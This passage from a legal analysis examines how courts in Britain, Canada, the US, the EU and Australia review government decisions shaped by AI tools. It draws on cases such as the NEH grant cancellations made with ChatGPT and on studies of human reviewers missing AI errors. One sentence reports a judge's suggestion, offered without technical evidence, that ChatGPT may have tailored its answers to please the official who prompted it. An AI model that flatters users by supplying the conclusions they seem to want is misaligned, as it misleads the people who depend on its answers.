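The basic British test is lighter than the American one. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), a cinema company challenged a town's rule that no child under 15 could attend on Sundays, even with an adult. The English Court of Appeal upheld the rule but said judges could intervene if a council ignored something relevant, considered something irrelevant, or reached a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. One example was dismissing a teacher for having red hair.

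A challenger will seldom win by calling an AI-assisted outcome absurd, because most such outcomes look ordinary. Officials regularly refuse applicants whose duties do not match the experience they claim, so Adé's refusal looks irrational only to someone who also reads her file. The rule about relevant matters is more useful to a challenger. If the law required the official to consider a medical letter that the system left out, the claimant does not have to show that the result was absurd.

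#### Closer scrutiny where rights are at stake

British judges expect a stronger justification when a decision affects basic rights, an approach they call "anxious scrutiny". Two challenges to the same policy show how much the choice of test can matter. In *R v Ministry of Defence, ex parte Smith* (1995), people dismissed from the armed forces for being gay argued that the ban was irrational. The Court of Appeal agreed that a greater interference with human rights needs more justification, but upheld the ban. Two of the claimants then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which in *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999) considered whether the ban was proportionate and found that it violated their right to private life. It also criticised the English test for setting the threshold for irrationality so high that judges could hardly consider whether the interference was justified.

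Since the Human Rights Act took effect in 2000, British judges have applied proportionality themselves in cases about the rights the Act protects. They consider whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefits justify the harm to the person affected. A police force that scans faces in a public street may therefore have to show that the technology helps to find suspects and that ordinary policing would not do as well, which is much more than it would have to show under *Wednesbury* alone.

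#### What officials must find out

A decision-maker also has to gather enough information to decide. British lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a case that *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies to AI. A council near Manchester had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones, but a newly elected council dropped the plan. The education secretary doubted that the new council could select pupils before the school year began, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so he ordered it to carry out the original plan.

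The House of Lords ruled against the minister in 1976. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed to answer it. The minister could intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably, not merely if its selection procedure might be unsatisfactory. He had never established whether the council could run a reasonably good selection without the teachers.

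Later rulings gave public bodies considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that the choice of inquiries is mainly up to the authority. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible.

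This duty matters for AI because other protections apply only to decisions that are solely automated. Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has given people the right to be informed about significant decisions of this kind, to obtain human intervention and to contest them. These rights do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if an AI recommendation largely determined it.

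Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on English administrative law, wants a stricter duty to inquire for decisions in which AI plays a significant part. He doubts the *Wednesbury* threshold is enough. As an alternative, he suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

Huq shares the concern but sees no need for a new threshold. The information an official needs depends on the power he is using and how he uses it. If he relies heavily on an AI recommendation, the system's suitability and reliability can matter so much that it is irrational to decide without knowing about them. An official would therefore have to inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case, and find out more about the system the more he relied on it.

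The two would probably agree about an official who knew nothing of the system's accuracy. They would be more likely to disagree about an authority that read the supplier's figures but never tested the tool on its own claimants. Under *Plantagenet Alliance*, the authority could argue that further testing was merely desirable. Huq could respond that heavy reliance on the tool made testing essential, but the court would still start from the authority's own view of what it needed to know. Craig's stricter duty would give the claimant a better chance, though judges would have to decide what counts as a significant contribution by AI.

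A case under a different duty helps both of them. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality because it had never checked its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The judges held that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy about its training data did not excuse the police. So a court can require a public body to investigate a system without the court having to assess the technology itself. But the police breached a more specific duty than the one in *Tameside*, which suggests that the general duty may not be enough.

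Neither approach helps people who do not know that AI was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI's involvement and that the right to an effective remedy is at risk.

### Canada: whether the reasons add up

Canadian courts presume that reasonableness is the standard for reviewing official decisions. *Vavilov* allows exceptions, including constitutional questions and cases where the legislature has provided an appeal to a court. Judges begin with the official's written reasons and look for reasoning that does not "add up", in the Supreme Court of Canada's phrase, or a conclusion that the law or the evidence cannot support. The challenger must show that the fault is central to the decision, and the court does not normally reweigh the evidence.

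This is closer review than *Wednesbury* in that a Canadian court can set aside a decision a sensible official might have reached if the actual official's reasons do not support it. Whether that helps with AI depends on what traces of the system appear in the reasons. A series of cases has tested this for Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that came up in the Quebec arbitration case.

Canada's immigration department developed Chinook in 2018 to cope with a growing number of applications. It displays information from the department's main database in columns so that officers can read it more quickly. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. The department says Chinook contains no AI for decision-making and makes no recommendations (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*).

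#### A general objection fails

In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a Federal Court of Canada case, an officer had refused an Iranian applicant a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. The applicant argued that the decision was unfair and unreasonable because it was based on AI in the form of Chinook.

Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case. According to the evidence, an officer had made the decision with "input assembled by artificial intelligence". He held that a decision must be judged on its reasonableness, whether or not the department used AI, and that any other approach "would elevate process over substance". The officer's notes supported the refusal by citing specific weaknesses in the business plan, such as a projected first-year profit of more than $540,000 with no evidence of any clients.

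The ruling is weaker support for other AI systems than it appears. Justice Brown described Chinook as AI, but the department describes it as a way of displaying data. He did not have to consider a tool that writes new text about an applicant. Visa applicants also have weak procedural claims. Canadian courts do not defer to the officer on whether a procedure was fair, but they hold that fairness requires little in visa cases because nobody has an unqualified right to enter Canada.

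A similar argument failed in *Raja* (2023), where the applicant had no evidence that Chinook caused the officer to miss anything. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants must show how a tool affected the outcome but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

#### Thin reasons lose

Applicants have done better by challenging the reasons for a decision. In *Safarian* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond considered a study permit refusal made up largely of standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. He accepted that officers may use such phrases, provided the court can tell that the officer thought about the case and why they decided as they did. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

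In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant had explained her study plan and change of career in some detail. Justice Grammond of the Federal Court of Canada thought the officer had considered a few selected facts and "generated boilerplate reasons by ticking boxes". He did not know whether Chinook had caused this. But he warned that such tools do not relieve officers of the duty to consider an application fully, and that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

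Justice Grammond's warning is consistent with *Haghshenas*. The court does not object to the tool, but if the tool leaves out something important that the officer should have seen, the omission may show in the reasons.

The Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) is the most detailed ruling on Chinook. Fatemah Mehrara, from Iran, had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted its work. She planned to bring her son and take a management degree in Canada so that she could start again. The officer doubted that she would return to Iran, partly because travelling with her son weakened her ties there and the degree did not seem a logical step in her career.

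Justice Michael Battista set aside the refusal because the officer had not explained why Mehrara's ties to Iran were weak when her husband was staying there, and had not addressed her detailed account of why she needed the course. Battista sent the case to a different officer.

Mehrara lost her arguments about Chinook. She asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that an officer has considered all the evidence. Justice Battista kept the presumption, because without it officers would have to discuss every document. He added that applicants should be able to rebut it easily when the reasons omit important evidence, and that they do not need the officer's whole file to do so.

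She also complained that the department had not kept the material Chinook generated. He found the material irrelevant to her case. The officer's working notes were temporary reminders, like sticky notes, and the final reasons had replaced them. The spreadsheet mostly repeated what was in the main database. Chinook can also display "risk indicators", warnings the department derives partly by searching past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other problems, but her file had none.

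The judge did criticise the department's practice of deleting all such material daily. He said it "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present, because the duty to justify public power would be hollow if nobody could find out how officials used it. In *Ocran* (2022), the same court had left open whether a record without Chinook's spreadsheets is deficient, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on *Mehrara*, says an applicant is entitled to know "not much at all" about AI use.

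Reviewing a decision by its stated reasons works well when a tool produces vague reasons, because a court can easily see the gap between them and the evidence. But generative AI can write detailed reasons that refer to the applicant's own documents. If those reasons are accurate, a refusal may survive review even if the officer never thought about the case.

#### The immunologist's refusal

The text in Adé's letter was detailed but wrong. In November 2024 the Canadian government had told Parliament that the immigration department used no external generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). Her letter was apparently the first refusal in which the department disclosed using generative AI. The department stated in the notice that an officer had verified all the generated content and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend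 the decision, according to a Toronto Star account quoted in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post by haroldbasset.

When journalists asked about the case, the department repeated that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026). Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how any person could have read the description and approved it, and he believed that the software had invented the duties. The press accounts do not establish whether the software did so, and a mix-up with another applicant's file could have produced the same letter.

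A court would not need to know which explanation was right, and she would not have to prove that AI caused the error. The department said it refused her because her duties did not match the experience she claimed, but the duties it cited were not hers. That finding had no support in her file, so the refusal would very probably be unreasonable under *Vavilov*. The presumption that the officer had considered all the evidence would not help the department, because the letter contradicted it.

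*Haghshenas* and *Mehrara* would do little to help the department on the AI question. Justice Battista found Chinook irrelevant because, at least in its current form, it did not add outside information or recast the evidence. If a generative tool supplied the duties in Adé's letter, it did add outside information.

The case did not produce a ruling on these points. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. The outcome of that second review is not publicly known.

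## Finding out what the AI did and who decided

Kémy Adé's lawyer believed that software had invented the duties in her refusal letter, but he had little evidence besides the letter. A court can order officials to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A federal court in New York did this in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and learned which AI tool an official had used, what he had asked it and what he did with the answers. It ruled against the government on 7 May 2026.

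### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, funds research, archives and museum projects. In early April 2025, scholars and institutions received letters cancelling more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million in all. Judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), traced the letters to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Neither had any experience in government or in assessing humanities projects.

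President Trump had told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. The NEH's own staff had rated grants from the Biden years as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation."

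The words "at all" made a "Yes" likely. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws and for an exhibition about whaling. It also answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. McMahon took that pair as evidence that race had made the difference. A court can make such a comparison without understanding how the model works, if it has the inputs and outputs.

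Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and he later testified that he did not think AI was appropriate for the task. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then sent the letters from an email address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. In the version that McMahon quoted, the letter cited the President's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

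### Why ChatGPT did not count as an intermediary

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this defence because DOGE staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as their own. She compared the government to a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for the invented citations in a brief. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official acts, they are its own for constitutional purposes.

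She found that nobody had reviewed the answers, since neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. In effect, she looked for an override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a person changes, and found no evidence that it was above zero. A rate of zero does not always prove rubber-stamping, because a very accurate system would leave a careful reviewer with little to correct. Here, though, the answers were often so weak that McDonald himself disowned several when lawyers showed them to him.

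McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. She cited no technical evidence for this suggestion, and her ruling does not depend on it.

She then had to decide who had made the decision. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", and his name was on the letters. But DOGE staff had prepared the lists, overruled his objections and sent the notices. He also could not explain why some grants survived, such as one for encyclopedia entries on Revolutionary-era Virginia. McMahon concluded that someone who could not say why he spared one grant and cancelled another was not exercising real authority.

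Courts could ask the same question of an official who signs fifty AI-drafted refusals a day. They would have to allow for ordinary forgetfulness, so notes made at the time of the decision would be better evidence than the official's memory.

### What the court held

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, because officials cancelled grants for expressing views that they associated with DEI, or for their perceived association with the Biden administration.
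- They violated the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth Amendment, because officials used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria.
- DOGE had no statutory authority to make them, because Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair.

She ordered the government to rescind the letters and barred it from enforcing them, but she did not order it to pay the money.

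The government had asked for rational basis review, a lenient US test for unequal treatment that requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim. McMahon instead applied strict scrutiny to the use of race, ethnicity, national origin and religion, which requires a compelling aim and narrowly tailored means. The government's use of ChatGPT to apply these criteria did not lead to a more lenient standard. She added that the cancellations would have failed rational basis review too.

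The finding about authority did not depend on AI, because DOGE would have lacked the power to cancel the grants even if Fox had chosen them by hand. If McDonald had made the decisions himself, the authority claim would probably have failed, but the constitutional claims could have survived because he would have used the same criteria.

The court did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, although some press reports say it found that they were. Two emergency orders from the US Supreme Court suggest that ordinary federal trial courts may lack jurisdiction over such claims when they concern grant money. McMahon chose to wait for a full ruling because the claim would not have added to the remedy. The case is therefore not a precedent on how arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to AI, even though a rationale that links Roman law to DEI looks like the kind of implausible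 explanation that *State Farm* condemned.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its page about the dispute, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, that the court is considering the equal protection question. No ruling on that appeal is known. The plaintiffs also have their own appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS, one of the plaintiffs.

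### How the evidence came out

American courts normally review an agency's decision on the administrative record, which the agency compiles. They presume that the record is complete, and a challenger usually needs clear evidence that something is missing to get more documents. In this case the government first produced 27 documents (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse counts 23). All came from the NEH, and none revealed any use of AI.

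The plaintiffs could show that the record was incomplete without proving that AI was involved. McDonald had said in a sworn statement that DOGE staff helped to identify the grants, yet the record contained nothing from DOGE. It also lacked a shared spreadsheet that officials from several bodies had edited, and attachments to the emails in which they approved the final lists. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce the whole record, which she defined as everything that the decision-makers had "directly or indirectly considered", including material from DOGE and other bodies outside the NEH. She also allowed the plaintiffs to question officials under oath.

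In January 2026 the government handed over about 3,700 more documents, which for the first time described the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. It held back another 96, claiming privilege, and McMahon ordered it to release those too. She found that officials who were not lawyers could not invoke lawyer-client privilege for messages in which they coordinated between agencies.

The plaintiffs complained that officials had failed to keep messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. McMahon assumed that some messages were gone but refused to impose penalties, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss harmed their case or that officials had intended it. Canada's immigration department creates a similar problem by deleting Chinook's output every day.

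Few claimants could repeat what was done by these plaintiffs, who included three national scholarly associations and challenged more than 1,400 decisions at once. Someone who has lost a single benefit payment may not find a lawyer willing to spend months arguing about documents. Most claimants also won't be able to point to invented citations, as Osman did in the Quebec arbitration case.

English law takes some of the burden off the claimant, at least in theory. A public body facing judicial review has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain openly to the court how it reached its decision, even if the claimant has not asked the right question. The duty works only if someone inside the organisation knows how the decision was made. McDonald could not have told a court about ChatGPT, because he did not know Fox was using it. Government lawyers preparing such a case therefore need to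 question the staff and outside contractors who handled the file, as well as the official who signed the letter.

### What a complete record should hold

For an AI-assisted decision, a court needs more than the final letter and the claimant's file.

| Item | What the court can check with it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with any standing instructions and settings | Which question the system answered, and whether it matches the legal test |
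| The model's name and version, and the date of use | Whether anyone can repeat the exercise, and whether the test results concern the same system |
| The inputs, including documents that the system retrieved itself | Whether the important evidence ever reached the system |
| The full output, including versions that nobody used | What the reviewer saw, and whether staff kept asking until they got the answer they wanted |
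| The reviewer's changes, with the reviewer's name and the time spent | Whether a person examined the case |
| Results of tests on similar cases | Whether the agency had grounds to trust the system for this task |

Officials need to save this material when they make the decision, because suppliers update and withdraw their models, and the same prompt can produce a different answer on another day. If an agency recorded only that an officer "used generative AI", nobody could work out a year later what the AI had done. Keeping the whole list would be excessive for a tool that only corrects spelling, but not for one that summarises medical evidence.

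McMahon's definition of the whole record clearly covers the prompt, the inputs and the answers that an official read. It covers test results less clearly, because officials may never have looked at them. If the agency did not test the system, the challenger can rely on the absence of results. The South Wales police lost their case over facial recognition partly because they had never checked the software for bias.

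American agencies may also object that AI output is part of their private deliberations. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that documents protected by the deliberative process privilege do not belong in the administrative record. The privilege exists to encourage officials to give frank advice, so the argument for applying it to a chatbot's draft is weak, though an agency could compare the draft to a junior official's memo. The argument is stronger for the prompt, which may show what an official was thinking. But a prompt like Fox's also sets the criterion for the decision, and a court can hardly review a decision without knowing the criterion.

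Some reformers want agencies to assemble much of this material in advance, in a "model dossier" for each system, so that claimants do not have to fight for it in each case.

### Legal tests for who decided

Because Congress had given the power to a particular official, McMahon looked past the signature to see who had made the decision. European courts make a similar inquiry because data protection law gives people special rights when a machine decides alone.

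#### The European Union: how much weight the score carries

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

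The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation if its score had not counted as a decision. The ruling closes that gap by placing the duties on whoever produces the score. A public authority that buys risk scores from a company could therefore find that, under the GDPR, the company has made an automated decision before any official reviews the case.

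The Court did not say how strongly the lender must rely on the score. The best evidence of reliance would be how often the lender grants a loan despite a low score, or refuses one despite a high score. An applicant is unlikely to have those figures, so a court or a regulator would have to ask for them.

#### The United Kingdom: whether a person was meaningfully involved

By contrast, British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test is in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, one of the February 2026 changes. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

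The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. As a safeguard, Article 22C gives the person affected a chance to comment on the decision, in addition to the rights to be told about it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Suppose a bank employee reads a loan application carefully, hesitates, and then follows the credit score, as she nearly always does. Her involvement was meaningful, so the decision probably falls outside Article 22C. Under *SCHUFA*, the score might still count as an automated decision because the bank draws strongly on it. British courts may take this European ruling into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

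The British test also depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement by a reviewer. In 2018 guidance on the older wording that both systems shared, the EU's data protection authorities said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. Fox had the practical power to reject ChatGPT's answers, but he had neither the expertise nor the applications. Experiments on human oversight have found that even a reviewer who meets all these conditions may not correct the system's mistakes.

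#### Australia: whether anyone reached a conclusion

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the lack of human thought worked against the individual. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and the Australian Taxation Office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest, because a computer system had generated the letter from a template using details entered by an officer, who had not checked it before it went out.

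The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court ruled 2–1 for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not decided to waive the interest, so the letter did not record a decision. Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, because agencies now make some decisions with little or no human thought. He also warned that people need to be able to rely on government letters. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

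If nobody considered the case, a European applicant gains rights, but under the *Pintarich* approach an Australian may have no decision to rely on. There may also be nothing to challenge under the statute Australians commonly use for judicial review, which covers "decisions". The approach can sometimes help the individual, since a computer-generated refusal that nobody considered may have no legal effect. Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating, as in Australia's Migration Act, which treats certain decisions made by computer programs as decisions of the minister.

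American courts could ask whether a human reached a conclusion, as the court did in *Pintarich*, without adopting that case's result. If no human had, a US court could set a refusal aside because the authorised official had not exercised the power. That would be closer to McMahon's reasoning, and it would not allow an agency to benefit from its own failure to check a letter.

### Trade secrets

A supplier may refuse to reveal how its system works, even after a court has found that the system shaped the decision. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

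The EU Court dealt with this kind of refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had turned down a customer for a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

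Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, when it ordered the government to disclose the source code of its BOSCO program, which electricity suppliers use to check which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, had asked for the code in 2018 after finding that the program was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount. Lower courts had refused, citing intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court gave weight to the public's interest in understanding software that determines social rights, and reasoned that outside scrutiny could also make a program more secure.

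The BOSCO ruling is a limited precedent for other kinds of AI. The program belonged to the state, so no private company's investment was at risk. It also applied fixed rules, which a programmer can read and compare with the law. A judge would learn very little from a large language model's source code about why it answered "Yes" to one grant and "No" to another. The answer depends on billions of numerical values set during training, which even the model's developers cannot fully interpret.

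For decisions that involve such models, most of the useful evidence is the agency's own rather than a supplier's secret, because the agency wrote the prompt, chose the inputs, received the output and employed the reviewer. OpenAI's secrets played no part in the NEH ruling. Secrecy remains a problem when a supplier writes the prompt into its own product or is the only one holding the test results. An agency can address both problems in the purchase contract by requiring the supplier to keep these records and show them to a court on request.

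## Whether human reviewers correct AI recommendations

British data protection law and the Canadian rulings on Chinook both give weight to whether an official or software made the decision. But an official's approval protects an applicant only if the official would notice the software's mistakes, and researchers have found that people often miss them.

### Ben Green's review of oversight policies

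Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

He concluded, first, that most people cannot provide the oversight that these policies require. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and when they depart from the advice, they usually make the result worse. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, persists after training and explicit instructions to check it.

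He also concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed tool and shifts blame for errors from the managers who bought the tool to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen the system.

Green also criticised the Wisconsin Supreme Court for relying on human discretion in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own judgment. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objected that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's discretion is a weak safeguard against its errors.

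The evidence he collected is mixed. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of the studies were also about risk scores and other predictions. Officials now work with language models that write fluent explanations and cite sources, so newer trials are a better guide to current practice.

### Caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the US benefit that helps poor households buy food. Thirty-one worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

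The chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers on average. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored about 76%. But when a suggestion was wrong, accuracy was about 18 percentage points below the 38% that people working alone scored on the same questions. On the easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

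The caseworkers agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often, and their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. They also rejected correct advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when the chatbot was always right.

The participants advise applicants and do not decide claims, and they were asked not to look anything up. An official who could consult the rules might catch more errors. But the participants answered questions one at a time with no backlog, which is easier than the work in most offices.

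A second trial involved officials who do decide claims. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for Colorado's unemployment office that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight called it useful and said they needed to edit its drafts. Yet senior staff who compared the questionnaires without knowing how each was written saw no clear difference in quality, and the tool saved an average of four seconds per draft.

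An agency defending its use of AI may tell a court that its staff like the tool and edit its output. The Colorado adjudicators did both, but their work was no better than without the tool. The result is less discouraging for inexperienced staff. Without the tool, the two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they had missed wrote weaker questionnaires than their colleagues. They caught up when they used it.

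### Doctors

Medical trials come closest to the usual pattern in government, where a trained professional receives a recommendation and takes responsibility for the result. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

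Those 23 reversals are only 3% of the 736 decisions, but most decisions did not test whether a doctor could resist bad advice, because the AI was usually right. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of those, or 35%.

Doctors were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 where no source seemed to support the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which doctors who received biased AI recommendations diagnosed less accurately, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

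Other medical studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis, found that pathologists went from right to wrong after seeing the AI's answer in 0.6% of observations. That figure covers every observation, including those in which the AI was right, so it shows that the combination of pathologist and AI was safe in that trial but doesn't measure how well the pathologists resisted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared information before a specialist appointment. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's material from the notes of those who had not, so the doctors were apparently not copying it.

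The caseworkers and doctors in these trials considered the questions and rejected some of the AI's advice, but they still missed many errors. In Britain their involvement would probably count as meaningful. A court can therefore accept a reviewer's signature as evidence of who made the decision, but the signature is weak support for deferring to that person's expertise, because it gives little reason to think they tested the AI's output.

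### Judges

The largest experiment on judges concerned speed more than oversight. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into groups, some of which received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT. They estimate that a district with a typical share of judges who received both the assistant and training in how to use it resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

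A low appeal rate is only a rough sign of quality, because many litigants cannot afford to appeal and appeal judges who defer to findings of fact will leave some wrong findings in place. The Pakistani judges also used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how judges respond when software recommends an outcome.

In a survey covered by LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026), only 4.5% of American federal judges said they had used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8% to draft orders, opinions or other documents for filing. According to PYMNTS, two judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* places the cases in New Jersey and Mississippi. The judges missed these errors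 even though judges are probably the most practised readers of legal text in government.

### Bail judges and risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment on recommendations to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. When police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. Court staff calculated a risk score from the person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turned the score into a recommendation. Staff gave the judge the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit, so the researchers could compare 948 cases in which the judge saw it with 943 in which the judge did not.

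Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge's decision differed from the AI recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and about 24.5% when the judge had. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It did not make the judge better at distinguishing people who would miss court or commit a new crime from those who would not.

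In most of the Dane County cases where the judge and the formula disagreed, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail. This leniency seems to have been justified, because following the formula alone would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

Elsewhere, human overrides have done harm. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Early results from Dane County also tentatively suggested that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. A court hearing a discrimination claim should ask for data on overrides broken down by group, because officials can apply neutral advice unequally.

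### Why the override rate proves little

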